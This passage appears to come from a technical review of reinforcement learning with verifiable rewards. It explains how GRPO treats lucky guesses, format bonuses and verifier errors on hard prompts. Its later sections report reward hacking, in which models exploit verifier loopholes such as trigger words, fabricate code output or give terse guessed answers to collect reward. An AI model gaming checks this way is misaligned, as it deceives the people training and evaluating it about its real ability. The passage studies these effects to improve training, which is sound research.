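On hard prompts, training barely discourages unsound reasoning. If unsound reasoning reaches the correct answer 1% of the time (q = 1%), its average advantage is −0.99 when half of the samples are sound (s = 0.5), but only −0.0095 when one in a thousand is (s = 0.001). That average includes the unsound samples that fail. At s = 0.001, an unsound sample that reaches the correct answer gets an advantage of +9.5, the same as a real solution.

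The theorem also treats unsound reasoning as one category, although some kinds pass more often than others. In a large group, an approach with success rate a has an average advantage of (a − p)/σ, where p is the overall pass rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Training therefore reinforces every approach that succeeds more often than p. Suppose a model attempts a derivation in 90% of rollouts and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. In the other 10%, it guesses a small integer and is right 5% of the time. The pass rate is 1.4%, so guessing has an average advantage of +0.31, while attempting a derivation has one of −0.03.

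The theorem still holds in this example, because successful derivations get +8.4. But the model chooses between deriving and guessing before it is clear whether the derivation will succeed, and at that point guessing has done better on average. Training also reinforces the correct steps in successful derivations, so the result depends on whether derivations improve before the model switches to guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a related conjecture that models guess an answer and then check it because, under this reward, doing so is always better than giving up.

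*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives a similar condition for tasks with several steps, showing that training is efficient when each wrong step makes a pass less likely. In one such task, the number of training iterations grows only with the square of the number of steps. The condition fails for parity, the task of deciding whether a selected set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Every wrong procedure for parity passes half the time, so a pass gives almost no information about which intermediate choices were correct.

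The evidence is mixed. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to inspect correct rollouts from three models on the DAPO training problems, and it judged 20–40% of them flawed. These flawed positives were most common on problems with low pass rates, as the formula predicts. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, also found more incoherent or wrong steps in correct rollouts on hard prompts that a model failed to learn.

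Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives remained at about 30% of correct rollouts. That share would have fallen if q, the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer, had stayed constant on a fixed set of equally hard problems. For example, if the pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the flawed share stays at 30%, q must rise from 7% to 31%. Training may therefore have strengthened flawed reasoning along with sound reasoning. Another possible cause is that the model began to pass harder problems, where the first passes are flawed more often.

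Correct answers with unsound reasoning can become more common during training, most clearly on ProverQA-Hard, a logic test. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the share of rollouts with correct answers from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share with sound reasoning only from 9.0% to 22.0%. If every sound rollout also had the right answer, the share with correct answers but unsound reasoning rose from 37% to 69%.

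On the hardest level of MATH, reasoning improved much more. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while its two measures of reasoning quality both rose from 0.23, one to 0.51 and the other to 0.42. Wen and colleagues counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO recipe outperformed the same model before that training at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand.

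These results show that a pass/fail reward can teach sound reasoning when real solutions are reasonably common. Starting accuracy would have to be far below 0.11 before most rewarded answers contained flawed reasoning.

### Training on easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined what happens when hard problems supply all the training signal. The researchers sampled eight rollouts per MATH problem from the untrained model. They called a problem easy if all eight passed, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. They then trained three models with GRPO on each subset and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

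| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |
| Easy | 33.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| Hard | 31.9% | 35.5% | 19.7% |

Training on hard problems alone gave the two Qwen models little or no improvement, while training on medium problems worked as well as training on the full dataset. We can conclude little from smaller differences, because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there raises the average across benchmarks by 0.67 points. That is as large as the 7B model's drop below its starting accuracy after training on hard problems, and larger than the advantage of medium problems over the full dataset in two of the three models.

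The researchers next trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten from each group. Training on any of the easy or medium problems raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, from 64.0% to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Three of the hard problems never produced a reward, and accuracy hardly changed in those runs. The model learned to pass the other seven almost every time, but test accuracy rose in four of those runs and fell in three, with results from 48.0% to 71.4%.

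The best of these hard problems was probably mislabelled as hard. Its pass rate was already 0.43 at the start of training, and a problem with that pass rate fails eight times in a row about 1% of the time. Among the other rewarded hard problems, three helped the model and three harmed it.

On a hard problem the researchers plotted, the model diverged much further from its starting point before reaching a high reward than it did on an easy or medium problem. They read this as a sign of brittle learning. But some of that divergence is unavoidable, because a model that starts with a pass rate of p and learns to pass every time must diverge by at least ln(1/p), which is 3.9 when p is 0.02 and only 0.2 when p is 0.8. A large divergence therefore does not show whether the model learned a solution or a shortcut.

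One harmful problem that allowed a shortcut was a geometry question with two parallel lines, a labelled angle of 130° and a right angle. The answer is easy to guess by subtracting 90 from 130, and one rewarded rollout consisted only of "\boxed{40}", the final answer in the required format. Over 58 training steps on this problem, the average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. GRPO's length adjustment may have accelerated the collapse, because it divides a rollout's update by its number of tokens and so reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly.

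The responses became shorter before accuracy fell, so a sudden drop in length could be an early warning. Other harmful problems had faulty reference answers. In one, the question was the total cost of pills over 14 days, which is $574, but the reference answer was the daily cost, $41. Such a problem looks hard because correct solutions are marked wrong, and any rollout that earns the reward has given the wrong total.

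### Changes inside the model

In the same study, the researchers looked for traces of these differences in the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents this activity as thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They trained the autoencoder on the activity of a model trained on all the problems, then applied it unchanged to models trained on each subset.

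To find features related to reasoning, the researchers scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to a list of reasoning words than to other text. Five features grew in importance only with easy problems, four only with medium ones and 35 only with hard ones. Some of the 35 promote words that are useful in proofs, such as "implies", "assume" and "achievable". Most of the others promote rare words, and the researchers think these features are probably statistical artefacts. Hard problems also suppressed the largest number of existing reasoning features.

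In the single-problem runs, easy problems strengthened features that respond to completed arithmetic, medium problems strengthened features for operations such as substituting and simplifying, and hard problems strengthened features for connecting words such as "therefore" and "so". This fits the idea that hard problems can teach the appearance of reasoning without its content. But it is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because such words also appear in sound proofs, and the researchers warn that active reasoning features are only a proxy for valid reasoning.

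### Penalizing flawed positives

If flawed positives mislead training, detecting and penalizing them should help. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a solution. The model earned a reward for correctly deciding whether a solution was flawed and lost up to one point for placing the error too far from its true position. Their method, FAPO, uses this model to assign a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 1 − λ to a flawed positive and −1 to a failure, where λ is the penalty for the flaw.

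With the default λ = 1, a flawed positive gets a reward of 0, so the group mean is the share of sound rollouts minus the share of failures. A flawed positive therefore has a positive advantage when failures outnumber sound solutions and a negative advantage when sound solutions outnumber failures. Ding and colleagues intend this switch because they think flawed positives help a weak model at first but later hold it back.

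For a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. The share of correct answers that Qwen3-32B labeled as flawed fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell from 45.7% to 42.0%, so FAPO did little to reduce flawed answers to multiple-choice questions. FAPO increased training time by less than 20%.

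The evidence that flawed positives are useful stepping stones is mixed. In a preliminary run, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as failures from the start of training. The model improved more slowly at first but ended well above ordinary RLVR on AIME 2024. They also varied how soon they stopped rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for flawed positives. The rewards below are calculated from the formula in *FAPO*, which does not match two of the λ values printed with these results.

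| Reward for a flawed positive | When its advantage turns negative | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary RLVR) | Never | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | Sound solutions exceed twice the failures | 34.6 |
| 0 | Sound solutions exceed the failures | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | Sound solutions exceed half the failures | 39.6 |

Results were better when the penalty took effect earlier. Flawed positives may speed up the first stage of training, but these scores give no reason to keep rewarding them for long. The share formula predicts that flawed positives will be common at low pass rates whether they help or harm training, so their frequency is not evidence that they are useful.

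Hard prompts are the exception, because FAPO's default barely affects them. In a group with one flawed positive and seven failures, the rewards are 0 and −1, and the flawed positive still gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as any answer that is the only one in its group to pass. Giving it −1 instead would make all eight rewards equal, so the group would provide no learning signal.

Whether it is better to have no reward signal than to reward a response with flawed reasoning and a correct final answer depends on what the response contains. Ding and colleagues show one that handles most of an algebra problem correctly, miscopies a coefficient and then guesses the answer. Reinforcing it would strengthen many useful steps along with the mistake, whereas a response containing only "\boxed{40}" has no useful steps to reinforce.

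Rewarding partial correctness can create a new shortcut. When Ding and colleagues based the reward on the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model began to leave out steps it was unsure of, and progress stalled after an early gain.

Wang and colleagues' method, SignBalance, doesn't judge the reasoning. It gives every pass the same advantage, however rare passes are, and divides an equal total penalty among the failures. The update is then proportional to (k/G)(S₊ − S₋), so a group of eight with one pass has a quarter of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with two-thirds under GRPO. On four benchmarks with a limited set of possible answers, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct averaged 43.1% accuracy with SignBalance and 38.5% with GRPO. On four with open answers, it averaged about 30% with both methods. On hard prompts, SignBalance reduces the influence of lucky guesses and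 rare real solutions by the same factor.

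## How a reward for format takes over when every answer is wrong

On the hardest prompts, every rollout in the group is wrong, so a pure pass/fail reward provides no learning signal. But many trainers add a second term to the reward, most often a small bonus for format. In these groups, the bonus is the only source of difference between the rollouts' rewards, and GRPO scales that difference up into a full-sized update.

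### Why trainers reward format

A verifier has to find the final answer before it can check it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs on a small budget, explains that a program that takes the last number in the text may pick up a figure repeated from the question, and one that compares strings rejects "1/2" when the reference answer is 0.5. Trainers therefore tell the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as inside the LaTeX command \boxed{} or between two tags, and many add a small reward for doing so. Agents need the right format to act at all, because a malformed tool call does nothing.

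On hard prompts the bonus has a second purpose. It gives the model something to earn before it can earn anything for correctness.

### Eight wrong answers

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts, all wrong, and three of them follow the format. The bonus is 0.1, so three rollouts get 0.1 and five get 0. Then

mean = 3 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.0375

standard deviation = 0.1 × √(3 × 5) / 8 = 0.0484

and the advantages are

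with format: (0.1 − 0.0375) / 0.0484 = +1.29

without format: (0 − 0.0375) / 0.0484 = −0.77

The size of the bonus multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide, keeps it:

| Bonus | GRPO, with / without format | Dr. GRPO, with / without format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.006 / −0.004 |
| 0.1 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.063 / −0.038 |
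| 1 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |

A trainer who sets the format bonus to 0.1 to limit its influence gets the same update from this group as one who sets it to 1. (Most software adds a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but at a typical value of 10⁻⁶ it makes no practical difference here.) The multiplier on the GRPO update is 0.48, compared with 0.33 for a group of eight with one correct rollout and no format bonus. Under Dr. GRPO with a bonus of 0.1, the format group's multiplier is about a fifth of that for the group with one correct rollout.

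Such groups are also far more common on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If each rollout follows the format with probability 3/8, nearly all of those groups contain some rollouts that follow it and some that don't. Out of 100 visits to such a prompt, about 90 therefore give a training signal for format alone, and about 8 give any signal for correctness. Dynamic sampling removes those 90 groups if it filters on correctness, but keeps them if it filters on total reward.

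If one of the three rollouts with the right format is also correct, it earns 1.1 and its advantage is +2.63. The two wrong answers in the right format now get −0.18, and the five without it get −0.46. GRPO still discourages wrong answers less when they have the right format, but it no longer reinforces them.

That holds only while the bonus is small compared with the reward for correctness. Suppose a trainer instead gives 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for any answer in the wrong format. In the same group, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.12 and the two well-formatted wrong ones get +0.71, so GRPO reinforces the wrong ones even though the group contains a correct answer. A correct answer outside the box would get a reward of −1.

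In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared training with a penalty of −1 for breaking the format to training with a reward for correctness alone. They used pretrained models without supervised fine-tuning, which often ignore formatting instructions. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training then collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that rigid format rules penalize correct attempts and so discourage exploration. That explanation fits the Llama result better than the Qwen one, since a model that already follows the format should rarely receive the penalty.

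### After the model has learned the format

A format bonus can affect training only while some rollouts in a group earn it and others do not. Once all eight earn it, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it out, so a group with only wrong answers again provides no learning signal.

*COPO* (2025) gave a reward of 0 for an answer that the program could not extract, 0.1 for an extractable wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned the format within 40 steps, but it could not produce correct answers on the dataset, so most prompts gave zero advantage and learning stopped. The format bonus is also a sparse reward for a model that rarely follows the format by chance. Two pretrained models without instruction tuning, of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, did not learn the format, and their average reward was still below 0.1 after 300 steps.

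Verma describes the same pattern in practice, in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero. On a chart of total reward, the run appears to improve steadily. According to Verma, users of training software often report this as a bug, although the software is optimizing the reward it was given. Plotting the format and correctness rewards separately shows the problem.

A side reward that keeps varying does more damage. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, and added a small reward for predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group fails, this reward enters the advantage calculation just as a format bonus would. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%, compared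 with 49.5% without the extra reward. The agents had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so they predicted perfectly but could not finish their tasks.

Either of two changes prevented the collapse. Success reached 51.6% when Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, and 39.6% when Wang kept the division but trained only on groups with at least one success. Most of these runs used a single random seed, but the gap between 1% and 51.6% is too large for that to matter much.

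Wang's baseline runs included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which is closer to a format bonus. GRPO's division amplified this penalty in all-fail groups too, but no baseline run collapsed, so amplification alone is not enough to make a run collapse. Wang proposes that a side reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while every sample fails, and more dangerous if the model can raise it without making progress on the task. A simple format bonus usually stops varying within a few dozen steps, so it usually wastes training rather than causing collapse.

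Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) report a more extreme result in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write 50 reward terms and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with each term added to three fixed rewards for format and correctness. Under the fixed rewards, a correct answer with perfect tags earns 8 points, a wrong answer with perfect tags earns 3.5, and a response with no tags earns −6.5. Perfect tags therefore add 10 points, while a correct answer adds only another 4.5.

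One of the 50 terms added up to 5 points for correct answers with very short reasoning. The model trained with it gave an extractable answer to 99.3% of the 1,319 test questions, but 1,270 of its answers were wrong. Training with only the three fixed rewards gave 43.8% accuracy, so the format rewards alone did not cause this. The brevity bonus required a correct answer, so the model could not have received it before solving anything, which is when Ahmadi and colleagues think it dominated. More likely, the model first received the bonus on easy questions by reasoning less, and then reasoned too little to solve most questions, which left format as nearly its only source of reward.

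### Training on format alone

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for any well-formed answer, right or wrong. For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did with a reward for correctness, and those steps accounted for about 85% of the total gain. After that, accuracy under the format reward barely changed, even after 100 steps.

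The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
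| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

A simple model accounts for both the fast start and the stall. Let r be the probability that a rollout contains the right answer, and f the probability that such a rollout also follows the format. A strict verifier then measures a pass rate of

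p = r f

Format training raises f towards 1, but unless it also improves the reasoning, r doesn't change and the pass rate p can't rise above r. If r is 0.5 and f is 0.2 on a prompt, format training can raise the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.5. If r is 0.001, the pass rate can reach only 0.001, so any gain is negligible.

Other work supports this reading. Xin and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 32.4% on MATH-500 and raised it to 63.0% with the format reward, but *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) lists the same untrained model at 61.8% on the same test. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 1.0% in Xin and colleagues' evaluation and 19.4% in Zeng and colleagues'. The prompts and checkers differed, so most of the gain from format training on these two models probably consists of answers that Xin and colleagues' initial evaluation failed to elicit or count. Mathstral-7B started at 51.4%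 on MATH-500 and gained only 0.6 points from the format reward, compared with 10.4 from the correctness reward.

Training without reference answers can get past this plateau. When Xin and colleagues also rewarded responses of moderate length, OctoThinker-8B rose to 35.7% and Mathstral-7B to 31.8%, much closer to the results with the correctness reward. But these models could already solve many of the problems, so the finding does not apply to prompts where r is close to zero.

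### When a hard prompt is only a formatting failure

The same formula shows that a low measured pass rate has two possible causes. The model may be unable to solve the problem (small r), or it may solve it but write the answer in a form the verifier rejects (small f). In the training logs, the second case looks the same as a hard prompt.

While looking for hard problems, Fu (2026), in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, sampled eight rollouts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images as well as text, on each of 52,964 visual mathematics problems. The training reward accepted only answers written as "Answer:" followed by the result. By that standard, 3.5% of the rollouts were correct, compared with 43.4% when Fu scored the same rollouts by meaning.

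If every strict pass is also right by meaning, f was about 8%. Perfect compliance would have raised the score twelvefold without one more solved problem. The effect on silent groups is just as large. If every problem had the average pass rate, 75% of groups of eight would be silent under the strict checker and about 1% under the other. (Real problems vary in difficulty, so the second figure would be higher in practice.)

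Selecting "hard" problems by the strict score would have collected problems that the model failed because of formatting. Reinforcement learning on those problems would then have raised the score quickly, but only by teaching the model to follow the format. Fu instead judged answers by meaning and kept the 21,630 problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. The 43.4% probably still includes some lucky guesses.

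Answer format also distorts comparisons between trained models, because training changes how a model writes. Fu compared eleven training methods and checked the automatic answer extractor against about 340 responses read by hand. The extractor had understated some methods' scores by up to 30 percentage points. One model appeared to have collapsed to 6.9% on a test set because the extractor could not read its answer format, "Final answer: A. 5." It scored 15.7% when a language model graded the full responses without labels showing which method had produced them. The two ways of scoring ranked nearly every pair of methods differently.

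Ahmadi and colleagues found a similar effect. When answers had to be inside the right tags, a model trained with three of the rewards from their search scored 58.5%, and one trained with five scored 65.1%. When they accepted a number anywhere in the response, the scores were 67.7% and 67.2%, so the two extra rewards mainly improved the model's use of tags.

Length limits can produce the same illusion. In one of Verma's evaluations, Qwen3 used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before it wrote a boxed answer, so a fallback rule took an intermediate number as its answer. With a longer limit and a strict rule for reading the boxed answer, the trained model scored 90.5% and the original 89.5%, a difference within the noise of a 200-question test.

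The remedy is cheap: before calling a prompt hard, read some of the failed rollouts or have a second model mark them by meaning.

### Gated, additive or no bonus

Verma's fix for the takeover is to pay for format only when the answer is right. With a bonus of 0.1, the reward becomes

R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × format)

where both terms are 0 or 1. All eight wrong answers in the central example now get 0, and the group is silent. If a group contains one correct answer with the format and one without, along with six wrong ones, their advantages are +1.84 and +1.62, so GRPO reinforces both and slightly prefers the first.

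Gating works as intended only if the verifier can recognize a correct answer outside the required format. If it cannot, an unformatted answer never counts as correct, and the gated reward is the strict pass/fail reward with a different scale. Gating removes the early signal that was one reason for the bonus, so a model that neither solves the problem nor follows the format learns nothing. It also doesn't stop the amplification on easy prompts. If all eight answers are correct and three follow the format, the advantages are again +1.29 and −0.77, and GRPO makes five correct answers less likely because of their layout.

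Removing the format bonus avoids these problems. Zeng and colleagues rewarded only correctness, gave simpler prompts to models that followed instructions poorly, and improved all ten models they trained. Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed under the format penalty, rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K. However, the verifier must then find answers in free text, which exposes it to the errors that Verma warns about.

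A third option, which Verma recommends, is a warm start that teaches the format beforehand through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. When Zeng and colleagues tried this on Mistral-Small-24B with about 15,000 short solutions, it raised accuracy early in reinforcement learning but lowered final accuracy. The loss was greater after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100, and the model also checked its work less often. The short solutions may have caused this, since they taught a terse style along with the format. A few steps on examples with longer reasoning might avoid the problem, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

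Against all this stands good evidence that a plain additive format reward often helps:

- Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates, each with its own format. They added a reward of up to 1 for using the right tags to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Without the format reward, accuracy was lower throughout and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. With it, the model was still improving after 2,000.
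- *Agent World Model* (2026) reports on agents that use tools over many turns. Without a format reward at each step, more than 20% of calls were still malformed after 50 training steps, and the agents completed fewer than 40% of their tasks. With it, errors soon became rare and rollouts took 27% less time.
- In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), removing the format reward lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multilingual school mathematics from 75.9% to 71.7%.

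These results are compatible with the central example, because correct answers were common in at least two of the three settings. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves about 60% of MATH-500 before training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 67% of the multilingual problems. Few groups in those two settings are entirely wrong, so correctness outweighs a modest format bonus in most updates. Lu and colleagues rewarded format because they wanted the model to reason in several styles, and without the reward it wrote in its usual way instead of following the templates. For the tool-using agents, making a valid call is part of the task.

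None of the three studies compared an additive bonus with a gated one on prompts that the model almost never solves. Based on the arithmetic, a gated bonus or no bonus should work better on those prompts, together with a verifier that can read answers in different formats. A trainer who needs the bonus's signal early in training can keep a small additive bonus and drop the division by the standard deviation, so that a bonus of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a correct answer.

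## Why loopholes in the verifier win when honest success is rare

A verifier can reward wrong answers by mistake, for example because it runs too few tests on a program or accepts any response that contains a certain phrase. A loophole is a way to get such false positives repeatedly, and a model that uses one is reward hacking. On a hard prompt, honest solutions almost never appear, so even a loophole that often fails can earn more reward than they do.

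### What a loophole has to beat

Suppose a model uses a loophole in a share h of its rollouts and attempts the problem honestly in the rest. Loophole rollouts pass with probability a and honest attempts with probability s. The pass rate is then

p = h a + (1 − h) s

Like a lucky guess, a loophole has an average advantage of (a − p)/σ in a large group. Substituting for p gives

a − p = (1 − h)(a − s)

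Training therefore reinforces the loophole whenever it passes the verifier more often than an honest attempt does. The table gives the loophole's average advantage if the model uses it in 1% of rollouts.

| Honest success rate s | Loophole always passes | Passes half the time | Passes 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −1.30 | −2.71 |
| 0.5 | +0.99 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | +2.86 | +1.30 | −0.17 |
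| 0.01 | +7.02 | +4.00 | +0.39 |

A loophole that works one time in 20 gets a clearly negative advantage on average if the model solves the problem half the time, but a positive one if the model solves it one time in 100.

A correct rollout gets the same advantage as a successful hack, so training reinforces both, and their frequencies decide which one takes over. *Wrong the Same Way* gives a formula for two answers that the verifier accepts on the same prompt, assuming that each prompt has its own parameters. If the model writes them with probabilities π₁ and π₂, then

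rate of change of ln(π₁/π₂) is proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − p)

When the verifier accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, training shifts the odds towards whichever is more probable. For a given gap between their probabilities, the shift is fastest when the pass rate is low. If the model writes the correct answer with probability 0.001 and the wrong one with probability 0.01, training favours the wrong one. If the correct answer had started at 0.5, training would favour it instead.

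### Random errors and errors that a model can trigger

Not every verifier error is a loophole. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Let f₊ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and f₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the model is right with probability s, the pass rate is

p = f₊ + J s, where J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

and so ∇p = J ∇s. As long as J is positive, the expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is only shorter. A systematic error depends on something in the response, such as a keyword or a layout, so a model can learn to trigger it or avoid it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger may stop progress or destroy what the model could already do.

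The slowdown from random errors is much worse on hard prompts. Under the same assumptions as the earlier signal-to-noise calculation, a trainer with a randomly faulty verifier needs

p(1 − p) / [J² s(1 − s)]

times as many rollouts for an equally reliable update. For a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers, this is 1.5 times as many at s = 0.5 and 26 times as many at s = 0.01. Rejecting 20% of right answers instead costs only a factor of 1.25 at s = 0.01, because there are so few right answers to reject.

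Models can tolerate a lot of random error in marking when they succeed often enough. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the marks flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, so the tolerance depends on the model.

### Triggers planted in an arithmetic verifier

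In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and they could compute true accuracy throughout training. The table shows single-answer accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at 20.6%.

| Verifier used in training | Accuracy afterwards |
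| --- | --- |
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Qwen learned to avoid systematic rejections. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, the model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Systematically accepting responses that contained a trigger word did far more damage, and the amount depended on the word. "Certainly" tends to open an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept much of its arithmetic ability. But soon nearly every response passed, which left almost no signal for further improvement. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote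 code-like text and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier, so it is negative if those responses are worse than average. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
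| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the phrase that triggered the verifier's error went with bad answers, training collapsed if the phrase was common. If it was rare, it faded out, because the model improved at the task before it had found the loophole often enough to learn it. The model also has to write the phrase at least occasionally to find the loophole. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier had no errors.

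In another experiment, the "python" trigger worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen run began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from true marks and does not depend on how often the trigger works.

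A better explanation compares the trigger with honest success. The models improved quickly at arithmetic, so honest attempts probably soon passed more than half the time, after which the trigger had a negative advantage. If honest success had stayed at 1%, a trigger that worked half the time would have kept an advantage of about +4 while it was rare. Egashira and colleagues did not test this case, because they chose problems on which the models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90%.

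The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage well. Accepting near misses only above or only below the true value did more harm than accepting both, even though it let through fewer wrong answers. Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to restore most of the progress lost in the plateaus caused by "Certainly" or near misses, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

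### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

A keyword can work as a loophole on every prompt, whereas a mistake in an answer key affects only one. This matters because all prompts update the same parameters. Suppose the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of the prompts, and every prompt has pass rate p. With the mean reward as the baseline, each prompt that accepts the answer pushes its probability up in proportion to 1 − p, and each prompt that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to p. The net push is

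u(1 − p) − (1 − u)p = u − p

so the wrong answer spreads if the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate. At p = 0.5, more than half the prompts must accept it. At p = 0.01, just over 1% is enough, because the prompts that reject it hardly push back when nearly everything fails.

The full result in *Wrong the Same Way* replaces u with a weighted share. A prompt gets more weight if the model is likely to give the wrong answer there, and if an update on it strongly affects other prompts. The threshold also moves as p rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early and retreat later. The result indicates whether a wrong answer will tend to spread or retreat, but doesn't guarantee it. It assumes equal pass rates and omits other influences that the researchers found to be about the same size.

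One experiment tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. The model was small enough that the exact probability of all 100 possible two-digit answers could be computed at every step. The verifier also accepted one wrong answer per prompt, and the number of prompts sharing the same wrong answer ranged from one to all 64. Before training, the model was right 44% of the time, and false positives made up about 13% of accepted answers.

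| After training with exact gradients | Different wrong answer on every prompt | Same wrong answer on all 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives among accepted answers | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| True accuracy | 97.4% | 84.0% |

Individual runs varied widely around the averages in the last column, with ten runs ending at false-positive shares from 2% to 56%. The contrast was sharper with GRPO and groups of eight, where the share of false positives fell by 10 percentage points when each prompt had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all the prompts shared one. The break-even point was about 27% of prompts.

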